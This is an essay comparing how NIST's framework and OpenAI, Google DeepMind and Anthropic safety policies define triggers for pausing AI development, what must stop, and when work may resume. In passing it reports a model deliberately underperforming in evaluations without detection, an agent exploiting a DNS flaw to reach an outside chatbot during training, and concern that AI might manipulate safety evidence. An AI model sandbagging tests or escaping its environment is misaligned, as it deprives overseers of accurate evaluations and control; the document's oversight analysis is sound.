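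The July revision made the threshold harder to cross at a time when Anthropic was getting close to it. A sceptic may conclude that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But the revision also gave outsiders something firmer to check, because Anthropic's fastest past rate of progress is on record, while nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic soon met the threshold despite the stricter wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company amended its prospectus, the document it files with US regulators for investors, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model had met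 the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The threshold includes the words "observe or expect", so Anthropic can meet it before any of its models does.

### Whether an outsider could tell

A threshold is specific if an outsider who had all the test results could tell whether a model had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to testing this. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. So even reviewers with unusually good access could not say definitely whether the threshold had been crossed.

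The easiest threshold to check is probably the part of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement that depends on elapsed time. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks. An outsider would need the dates and would have to agree with OpenAI on what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind's automation level and Anthropic's cost ground are harder to check because they require evidence that AI can do every part of a job, but they at least specify the staff and the approximate cost.

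The weapons thresholds are much less specific. If 10% of novices in a trial completed a key laboratory task with the tools available in 2021 and 18% completed it with help from a model, an outsider would not know whether OpenAI considers the difference "meaningful" or Anthropic considers it "significant", because neither gives a figure. Google DeepMind's version also depends on "reference scenarios" that its framework does not describe.

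Critical cyber capability is somewhere in between. OpenAI based its finding about Astra partly on working attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. An outsider could confirm that the attacks worked and still disagree about whether this amounted to "many" critical systems.

The companies could publish the scores they treat as warnings, which would at least make it clear when a model had passed them. But more precision would have drawbacks. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in version 2.0 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It still says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

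The outsider could never apply NIST's trigger from test results alone, because they would also need to know the organisation's risk tolerance. If that tolerance is a written number, the check is as simple as it was for the repair assistant. For an ordinary product with good injury data, NIST's trigger can therefore be more specific than most of the companies' thresholds. It is least specific for frontier models, which have no agreed rate of harm to compare with a limit.

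### Proof that an ability is present or absent

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a company also needs a standard of proof. It can act only once it has shown that the model has the ability, or as soon as it cannot rule the ability out.

Suppose each of ten models has a one-in-five chance of having a dangerous ability. A company that waits for proof would restrict none of them and, on average, leave two dangerous models unrestricted. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out the ability would restrict all ten, about eight of them unnecessarily. The choice depends on how the harm from two dangerous models compares with what is lost by restricting eight safe ones. The more cautious standard is easy to defend for a model that could help start a pandemic.

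OpenAI used both standards for Astra. It tightened its controls while it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and later concluded that the model met the threshold. Version 2 of its framework does not clearly require the cautious standard. In it, OpenAI says that it will begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need extreme caution. But its advisory group can find that a model has not reached a level if the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds.

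Anthropic has changed how it treats doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 2.0 required it to show that a model was a sufficient distance from each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold crossed only if it determines that one of the two grounds applies. Its conclusion about Mythos 5.2 was uncertain, which would have been a problem under version 2.0 but left the model below the threshold under version 3.4. Anthropic uses a more cautious standard for misaligned systems, where it is enough that sabotage is plausible. Google DeepMind builds caution into the definition of its stealth level, but describes its five critical levels as things a model can do or has done.

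NIST's texts also differ on the burden of proof. Measure 2.6 puts it on the developer, whereas the cease clause applies when a system "presents" unacceptable risk, which seems to require somebody to establish that the risk exists.

The cautious standard is also flawed, because nobody can completely rule out an ability in a model that users keep finding new ways to use. In practice a company must have some minimum probability in mind, but none of the three companies states one. As models improve, a company may be unable to rule out anything, and the standard would then no longer distinguish one model from another. It makes sense to require less proof for minor measures, such as extra monitoring, than for halting a training run.

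### For and against capability triggers

The main argument for capability triggers is that they can apply before anyone has been hurt. Two of the cease clause's three examples concern harm that is imminent or already happening, and waiting for such harm would be too late with an engineered disease. OpenAI limits its tracked categories to harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied for much the same reason. Capabilities are also easier to test than risks. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but they have little evidence on how many people would attempt an attack with that help.

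The companies cannot always set the right threshold in advance. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not call for those safeguards. Pausing at that threshold would have brought little benefit.

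Tests can also mislead. A model may do too well because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing cyberattacks, so it built another test from newer flaws. More dangerously, a model may do worse in testing than in real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's framework recommends a conservative upper estimate of a model's ability where such behaviour can't be prevented. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

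Even accurate tests of ability miss how people use a model and what it tends to do. The Hugging Face break-in happened before OpenAI had placed any model at Critical, the only level at which its framework calls for a halt to development. The missing safeguards around the test mattered more than whether the model had reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework that better reflects the environments in which its models operate. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems already accounts for those environments to some extent.

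### Three hard cases

The two kinds of trigger differ most clearly when either ability or harm is present without the other. The table shows whether each text calls for a stop in such cases, leaving aside other laws and company rules.

| Case | NIST | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lending model discriminates severely | Yes | No | No | No |
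| A model passes a threshold but is locked away | Only if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes at Critical, no at High | No, if security is adequate | No, unless a commitment about competitors applies |
| Many moderate harms, no threshold crossed | Possibly | No | No | No |

In the first case, a bank uses an AI model that turns down qualified mortgage applicants from one ethnic group. Over a year, 20,000 families have to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of $15,000 each, and some lose their homes. Severe harm is occurring, so under NIST's clause the bank should stop using the model until it can manage the risk. The total loss of $300 million is about a thousandth of what OpenAI means by severe harm. Even if the loss were $300 billion, OpenAI's commitment would not apply, because lending discrimination is not a biological, cyber or self-improvement capability. It also matches none of Google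 DeepMind's or Anthropic's thresholds. The three companies deal with such harms, if at all, through their usage rules and other safety policies.

In the second case, a developer finds that a new model can enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new pathogen. It encrypts the weights, stores them on isolated machines and lets nobody use the model. Under NIST's clause, the decision depends on the remaining risk. The harm would be catastrophic, but the developer could reasonably accept the risk if theft and misuse are unlikely enough. OpenAI's version 2 is stricter because this is a Critical ability. It calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, whether or not it plans a release. If the model had reached only High, OpenAI would need strong security but could continue. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment,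 so adequate security for the weights would be enough. Anthropic's weapons thresholds call for protections, not an automatic stop, and the model would not meet its threshold for misaligned systems because nobody relies on it.

The reason to stop developing even a model that is locked away is that security can fail, and further development would make the model more dangerous if it escaped or someone stole it. A capability trigger can still seem excessive in this case, since the model harms nobody while it stays locked away. The argument for stopping is strong for an ability that could kill millions, but much weaker for one near the bottom of the High range.

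In the third case, a chatbot with a billion users gives slightly bad advice about taxes, repairs and purchases. The advice costs the average user $250 a year, or $250 billion in total. That total is within OpenAI's range for severe harm, but the harm doesn't meet OpenAI's other criteria, because people got bad advice before AI and can correct many of the mistakes. Google DeepMind would deem the model acceptable because it has reached none of the levels in the company's framework. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, although the company says it may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover.

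NIST's clause could apply, since an organisation can decide that the total loss is unacceptable. It would also have to ask whether the chatbot's good advice saves people more than the bad advice costs them. But whether the clause applies may depend on how the organisation expresses its risk tolerance. If each person uses the chatbot 1,000 times a year, the average loss is 25 cents per use, which almost any company would accept. The clause does not specify whether to count harm per use or in total.

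## What has to stop and when work may resume

Once a trigger applies, a company can withhold the model from the public, stop its own staff from using it, stop training it, or delete its weights. Withholding the model prevents misuse by customers, but not theft of the weights or sabotage by a model already in use inside the company. Stopping training prevents the model from gaining new abilities but leaves its existing ones in place. The weights can still be stolen unless the company deletes every copy.

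NIST's cease clause covers development and deployment together. The companies mostly separate them, and at most of their thresholds they would hold back a release while training continues. The table shows what each text calls for when a model has met the trigger but the safeguards aren't ready. It includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, because those rules went furthest on withdrawing models and deleting weights.

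| Text | Public release | Internal deployment | Further training | Keeping the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, cease clause | Stops | Stops | Stops | Not covered |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Waits for safeguards | Waits only for large-scale use of a model at High in cybersecurity | Continues under strong security | Allowed under strong security |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Waits for safeguards | Waits for safeguards | Halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Not covered |
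| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, misuse levels | Waits for a review | Continues | Continues if security is adequate | Allowed if security is adequate |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, AI research levels | Waits for a review | High-risk uses wait for a review | Continues if security is adequate | Allowed if security is adequate |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Ends if temporary measures fail | Needs access controls and monitoring | Pauses until security is adequate | Ends if nothing else makes them secure |
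| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Waits in two cases that depend on competitors | Waits in the same two cases | Waits in the same two cases | Not covered |

### Public release

OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. Google DeepMind allows external deployment of a model that has reached one of its capability levels "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". It can skip the full capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers if it judges the risk of that limited release acceptable.

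For its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, but it doesn't say it would withhold a model if those protections fell short. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments that don't depend on competitors.

Withdrawing a released model is harder than delaying one, and the companies' current texts are less specific about withdrawal. Suppose a month after release, users find a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would first have tried interim measures, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or making its monitoring more sensitive. If those had not reduced the risk enough, Anthropic would have replaced the model with one below the threshold. The withdrawn model could have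 returned once its safeguards met the required standard.

OpenAI promises less in the same case. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether they are still sufficient. Google DeepMind says incidents may lead it to update its safeguards and its assessment of the risk. Either company might well withdraw the model, but neither has committed to it. Anthropic's remaining promises are to "delay" deployment, which fits an unreleased model better than one already in use.

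### Use inside the company

OpenAI's rule for internal deployment of a model at the High level depends on the type of ability. A model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A model at High for biological weapons needs safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access. A model at High for self-improvement needs only security controls, so OpenAI could use it throughout the company without first showing that it was aligned.

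Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached one of the AI research levels needs a review before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Staff could use the same model for routine work without that review. For the misuse levels, Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own employees. This approach avoids reviewing harmless work, but staff can start using a model for high-risk work without a new release, so someone has to notice when they do.

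OpenAI has since described stricter practices than those in version 2. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before employees can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Outside that environment, the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

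### Further training

According to METR, developers' policies commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are in place. But its comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Of the three companies' current policies, only OpenAI's has a general instruction to halt development in that situation.

Under the table of thresholds in OpenAI's version 2, the company must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical in any of the three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes the safeguards for High in some detail but sets no standard for Critical. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, the company therefore had not yet specified the safeguards and controls needed to end a halt.

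The better reading of the table is that OpenAI has to write the standard before it resumes training and have the safeguards working when it does. Taken alone, the word "specified" could be read as letting OpenAI resume as soon as it had written a suitable standard, even if it had built none of the safeguards. But OpenAI says elsewhere in version 2 that Critical models require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

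OpenAI also doesn't define "further development". A strict reading would rule out training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which might be one of the missing safeguards. Read as strictly, NIST's clause would rule out repairs too. In August 2026, before it had placed any model at Critical, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. This kind of halt lets a developer gather the evidence it needs to restart, but someone has to decide how small a run must be.

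Google DeepMind once had a rule closer to OpenAI's. In the first edition of its framework, from May 2024, Google said that if a model reached a warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early warning tests. So even then, Google could have responded without stopping. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists that edition as defunct in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

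Version 3.1 contains no such hold. Google now requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". At the AI research levels, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, but again not for further development. Google DeepMind still deems a model acceptable for further development only if its weights are adequately protected. This could imply that training must stop if they aren't, but Google doesn't say so. Google can also meet the condition by matching the security of similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

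If the weights are secure, there is a reasonable case for letting training continue, but it is weaker for models that act during training. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in the settings that translate internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The harm appears to have been small, but the model had got out of its intended environment while still in training.

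Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have compared a model in training with any existing model that needed stronger security. If the new model's capabilities were comparable or greater, Anthropic would have paused its training until the security was in place and sufficient. Without this comparison, Anthropic could have restricted a dangerous model while training an even more dangerous one.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two scenarios. Both depend on what competitors are doing and concern models past the threshold for automated research, so a model that had crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger the promise. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, without committing to it. Anthropic also doesn't say whether "AI development" means training one model or all of the company's work on more capable models.

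### Keeping the weights

Under its former policy, Anthropic would delete a model's weights as a last resort if it could not secure them to the required standard, even with an interim measure such as moving them to an isolated network. Anthropic expected to need such strong restrictions rarely, because interim measures would usually be enough. None of the four current texts requires deletion.

If a company deletes a model, it loses what it spent on training, and researchers can no longer study how the dangerous ability arose. The company still has the data and methods, so it could train a similar model again. Deletion also doesn't recover stolen copies, and outsiders have no good way to confirm that the company erased its backups. Isolating the model is therefore better when it works. Deletion makes sense when even an isolated copy is at serious risk of theft and the harm would be catastrophic.

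Google DeepMind relies on security instead, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The company recommends a level slightly above 2 for models that reach its misuse levels, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that can automate a research team's work. But Google stresses that the whole industry must adopt level 4, and it can accept less if it judges the protection adequate, so a company may still be following the framework if it keeps such a model's weights under weaker security.

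### Evidence needed to resume

Under NIST's framework, work may resume once the risks can be "sufficiently managed". OpenAI requires them to be "sufficiently minimized", Google DeepMind requires a reviewed safety case, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" in one of its two scenarios. In every case somebody has to decide what is sufficient, acceptable or strong, but the documents differ in what the developer has to show that person.

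NIST does not ask for a particular document in the cease clause. An organisation could reuse the safety demonstration in Measure 2.6, but that covers deployment, not a return to development.

OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report on the planned deployment. The report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. It can also ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

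Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon. A filter stops 99% of them, so 10 get through. Monitoring normally catches 90% of such people before they can do harm, so if the two defences fail independently, 1 of the 10 succeeds. But anyone skilled enough to beat the filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring, in which case most of the 10 could succeed. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard must work, but version 2 doesn't specify whether one success, or ten, would be acceptable.

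Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an argument that others can assess, showing how the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. It can draw on the size of the release, the record of past misuse and tests of the safeguards. Google's reviewers ask whether the proposed deployment still raises the likelihood of harm by more than an acceptable amount. Google also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so the effect of further delay on innovation can influence the answer.

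Engineers in other dangerous industries already use safety cases, but those for AI may not be as rigorous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration because models develop new and complex behaviour as they improve, which makes it hard to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI nonetheless argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to provide evidence even for models that had crossed no threshold, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

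As written, Anthropic's condition is the most demanding. For a model past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal the weights. The argument must also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has dangerous goals. Anthropic expects this to require security at about RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Because AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument, the company would also have to check whether they had manipulated the evidence.

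But Anthropic could resume without meeting this standard. If it is delaying because it has the lead, the delay also ends once it no longer believes the lead is significant. In the other scenario, it only has to reduce overall risk at least as much as its competitors do, as far as it can tell. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good safety argument, and thinks independent bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

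A failure to meet these conditions is easiest to see when a company releases a model. Outsiders can then look for weaknesses in the model themselves. For each major deployment, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying, and for a model above High it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise the details. Google DeepMind does not promise to publish its safety cases, but it aims to inform the authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

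Training that resumes too early is much harder to detect. If a company promised to wait for better security but restarted a run after two weeks without it, customers would not notice. Anthropic's Risk Reports help somewhat, because the company must explain in them how it decided to use certain models internally and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also discloses the existence of every redaction, and it must commission an outside review if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. But months can pass between reports, and an outside reviewer then has 30 days to comment, so the public might learn of a bad decision long after the work resumed.

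### Stopping in a safe manner

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud, and the developer withdraws the model overnight because it can also plan cyberattacks. Criminals could exploit the gap in the bank's fraud checks. A notice period would give the bank time to prepare but leave the dangerous ability available for longer. The developer could instead block cyber requests while the fraud checks continue, or have a weaker replacement ready, as Anthropic's former policy envisaged. If neither works and the danger is catastrophic, the bank has to accept the interruption.

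The developer may also depend on its own models for security. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A company that switched off all its strongest models at once could disable its own defences while the weights were still on its servers. It would need people or older models ready to take over the security work and guard the weights for as long as the pause lasted.

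Stopping a training run wastes little computing, but leaving the chips idle afterwards is expensive. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so they can usually restart from the latest one. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and the developer saves a copy every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most about $200,000 of computing. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks costs about $67 million, though the developer can recover some of that by giving them other work. A company therefore has little financial reason to avoid a brief stop, but a strong one to end it quickly. The saved copies also need protection, since a model halted partway may already have a dangerous ability but not yet have had its safety training.

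When an AI agent is already misbehaving, speed matters most. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. 日本時事新聞 reports that the stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to build a stop function into their own programs. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The system also halts the output of frontier models in research if Control Room itself fails.

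The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. When the OpenAI agent reached the outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would have made little difference. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model in research has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that case. Halting a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done, and programs it has started may keep running. Halting output also wouldn't stop the first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing data rather than from its own attempts.

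Restarting can be gradual. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. For Astra, the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments. That order makes sense when work was paused because safeguards were missing, as long as the safety work doesn't need the access that made the model dangerous.

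## Whether a developer may continue because its rivals do

NIST's cease clause has no exception for competition, so an organisation whose AI system presents an unacceptable risk should stop even if a rival is selling something more dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take other developers into account in some way.

The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a model by its absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, while marginal risk is what it adds to the risk from other developers' models. Suppose a rival's model already creates a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. A new model would create a 5% chance if it were the only one available, but many attackers could use either, so releasing it would raise the total only to 5.5%. Its absolute risk is 5% and its marginal risk is 1.5 percentage points. A company that looks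 only at marginal risk may release a model it would have held back if it had been first.

Marginal risk is a better guide to some dangers than to others. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second may add little risk. But if a model sabotages safety research at the company that made it, the danger is new regardless of what rivals have released.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

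Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

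Under these conditions, OpenAI can't relax its safeguards because of a rumour about a rival, and a rival's carelessness with a cyber model gives it no reason to relax its biological safeguards. Confirmation should be feasible for a released model, which anyone can test, but is much harder for a model that a rival uses only internally. OpenAI's public summary of the clause mentioned only releases, but the framework also covers development.

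OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. If its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 70%, which would let through 30% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. The limit on overall risk therefore matters more, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be "meaningful". Small increases could also accumulate, since ten adjustments that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk add a full point in total, even if each looks negligible when OpenAI makes it.

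The clause is about safeguards, but it could also shorten a stop, because OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and a lower standard would be easier to meet.

Rivals can also influence an ordinary release decision. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could decide that a model adds little to an already high baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had relaxed anything.

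### Google DeepMind and shared security

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind considers other developers when it sets security for model weights, and may do no more than match the security of similar models. It wants the whole industry to adopt its strictest level.

Suppose, for example, that three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 20%. If all three do, it falls to about 3%.

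Companies reduce the risk far more by acting together, but the single company in the example still removed about a quarter of it. So the example supports a common standard but gives no company a reason to wait for one. To justify waiting, a company would also have to argue that its own security effort increases risk elsewhere, perhaps by slowing it down so much that a careless rival takes the lead.

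### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic sets out its position in Appendix A of its policy, which describes three situations involving competitors. In version 3.4, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" once it has crossed the company's automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises | Promises delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
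| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

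Anthropic promises to delay in the two situations where a pause would do the least harm. If it has a clear lead, no competitor is close enough to overtake it at once, and if its competitors are all careful, it matters less if one of them overtakes it. The third scenario also covers models below the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise a delay there.

Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic then isn't safely in the lead, and its competitors aren't all careful. The second scenario is particularly fragile because it requires every relevant competitor to be able to show that its risks are contained. If there are four, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to do so, the chance that all four can is only 24%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can, and it admits that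 it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic is therefore usually free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors. This became a practical problem in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. Since then, its commitments have depended largely on what it knows about its competitors.

Outside the scenarios, Anthropic says in version 3.4 only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The appendix of version 3.0 had no such sentence. Anthropic says it had always been free to pause and clarified this after readers' comments. The sentence allows for decisions such as the training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026.

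If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also report any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if marginal risk played a major role in the decision. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small, which helps prevent comparisons with worse models from obscuring the danger of its own.

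### How Anthropic withdrew its general promise

In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment already had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier editions. The first edition allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

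Before version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from safeguards it thinks it can maintain alone, and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them too or it has a clear lead. It turned the more demanding measures, such as protecting weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the protections already in place, so the change mainly affected future models.

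Anthropic explained the change partly by the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade many people.

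Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

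Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thought the only plausible ways to protect models against state-backed attackers in the time available were to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument can be set out in four steps:

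1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. A careful developer that pauses falls behind and loses some of its ability to do safety research and influence others.
3. Developers with weaker safeguards then set the pace.
4. So a pause by one careful developer can increase the total risk.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second depends on how long the pause lasts. A company probably keeps its researchers and customers if it stops for three weeks, but may lose both if it stops for three years. The third step is less obvious than it looks, because a competitor's pause doesn't speed up a careless rival that is already working as fast as it can. The pause might still help the rival attract investors and staff, or lead other companies to copy its practices.

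A pause could also slow rivals down. With less competitive pressure, they may spend longer on testing, and a costly pause may convince governments that the danger is real. The argument for continuing therefore holds only if a pause's harmful effects on rivals' behavior outweigh its helpful ones by enough to cancel out the safety gained at the company that paused.

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, of which the careful developer contributes 3 percentage points and its rivals 7. A pause cuts the careful developer's share by 1 point but raises its rivals' share by x points, so the new total is (9 + x)%. The total falls to 9.4% if x is 0.4 and rises to 10.5% if x is 1.5. In this example, the pause increases the total risk only if x is greater than 1, meaning that the rivals' contribution grows by more than a seventh.

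Nobody knows x exactly, so a developer would have to average over its possible values. If there is an 80% chance that x is 0.2 and a 20% chance that it is 3, the average is 0.76, and pausing lowers the expected risk. If the worse figure is 5 instead of 3, the average rises to 1.16, and pausing raises the expected risk, even though there is still an 80% chance that it would reduce the risk. The case against pausing can therefore depend heavily on a small chance of a very bad outcome, such as a reckless developer gaining a lasting lead.

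The length of the pause may matter just as much. Suppose the first month of safety work removes 0.8 points of risk and the next eleven remove only another 0.2, while every month of delay adds 0.1 points through rivals. A one-month pause then reduces total risk by 0.7 points, while a twelve-month pause increases it by 0.2. An argument against stopping for a year may therefore not apply to stopping for a month, and a company that can't promise a long pause might still be able to promise a short one.

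Anthropic concludes only that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe. That is a fair reason not to promise a pause in every case, but it doesn't show that continuing is right in any particular case. Anthropic also said in both versions 3.0 and 3.4 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

### Evidence about the effect on rivals

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives an estimate of x or a method for making one. The closest thing to a test came in August 2026, when OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI attributed the urgency of its safety work to the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research, so its reasons concerned its own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the decision came days after Anthropic insisted its safety measures were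 solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios thought the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

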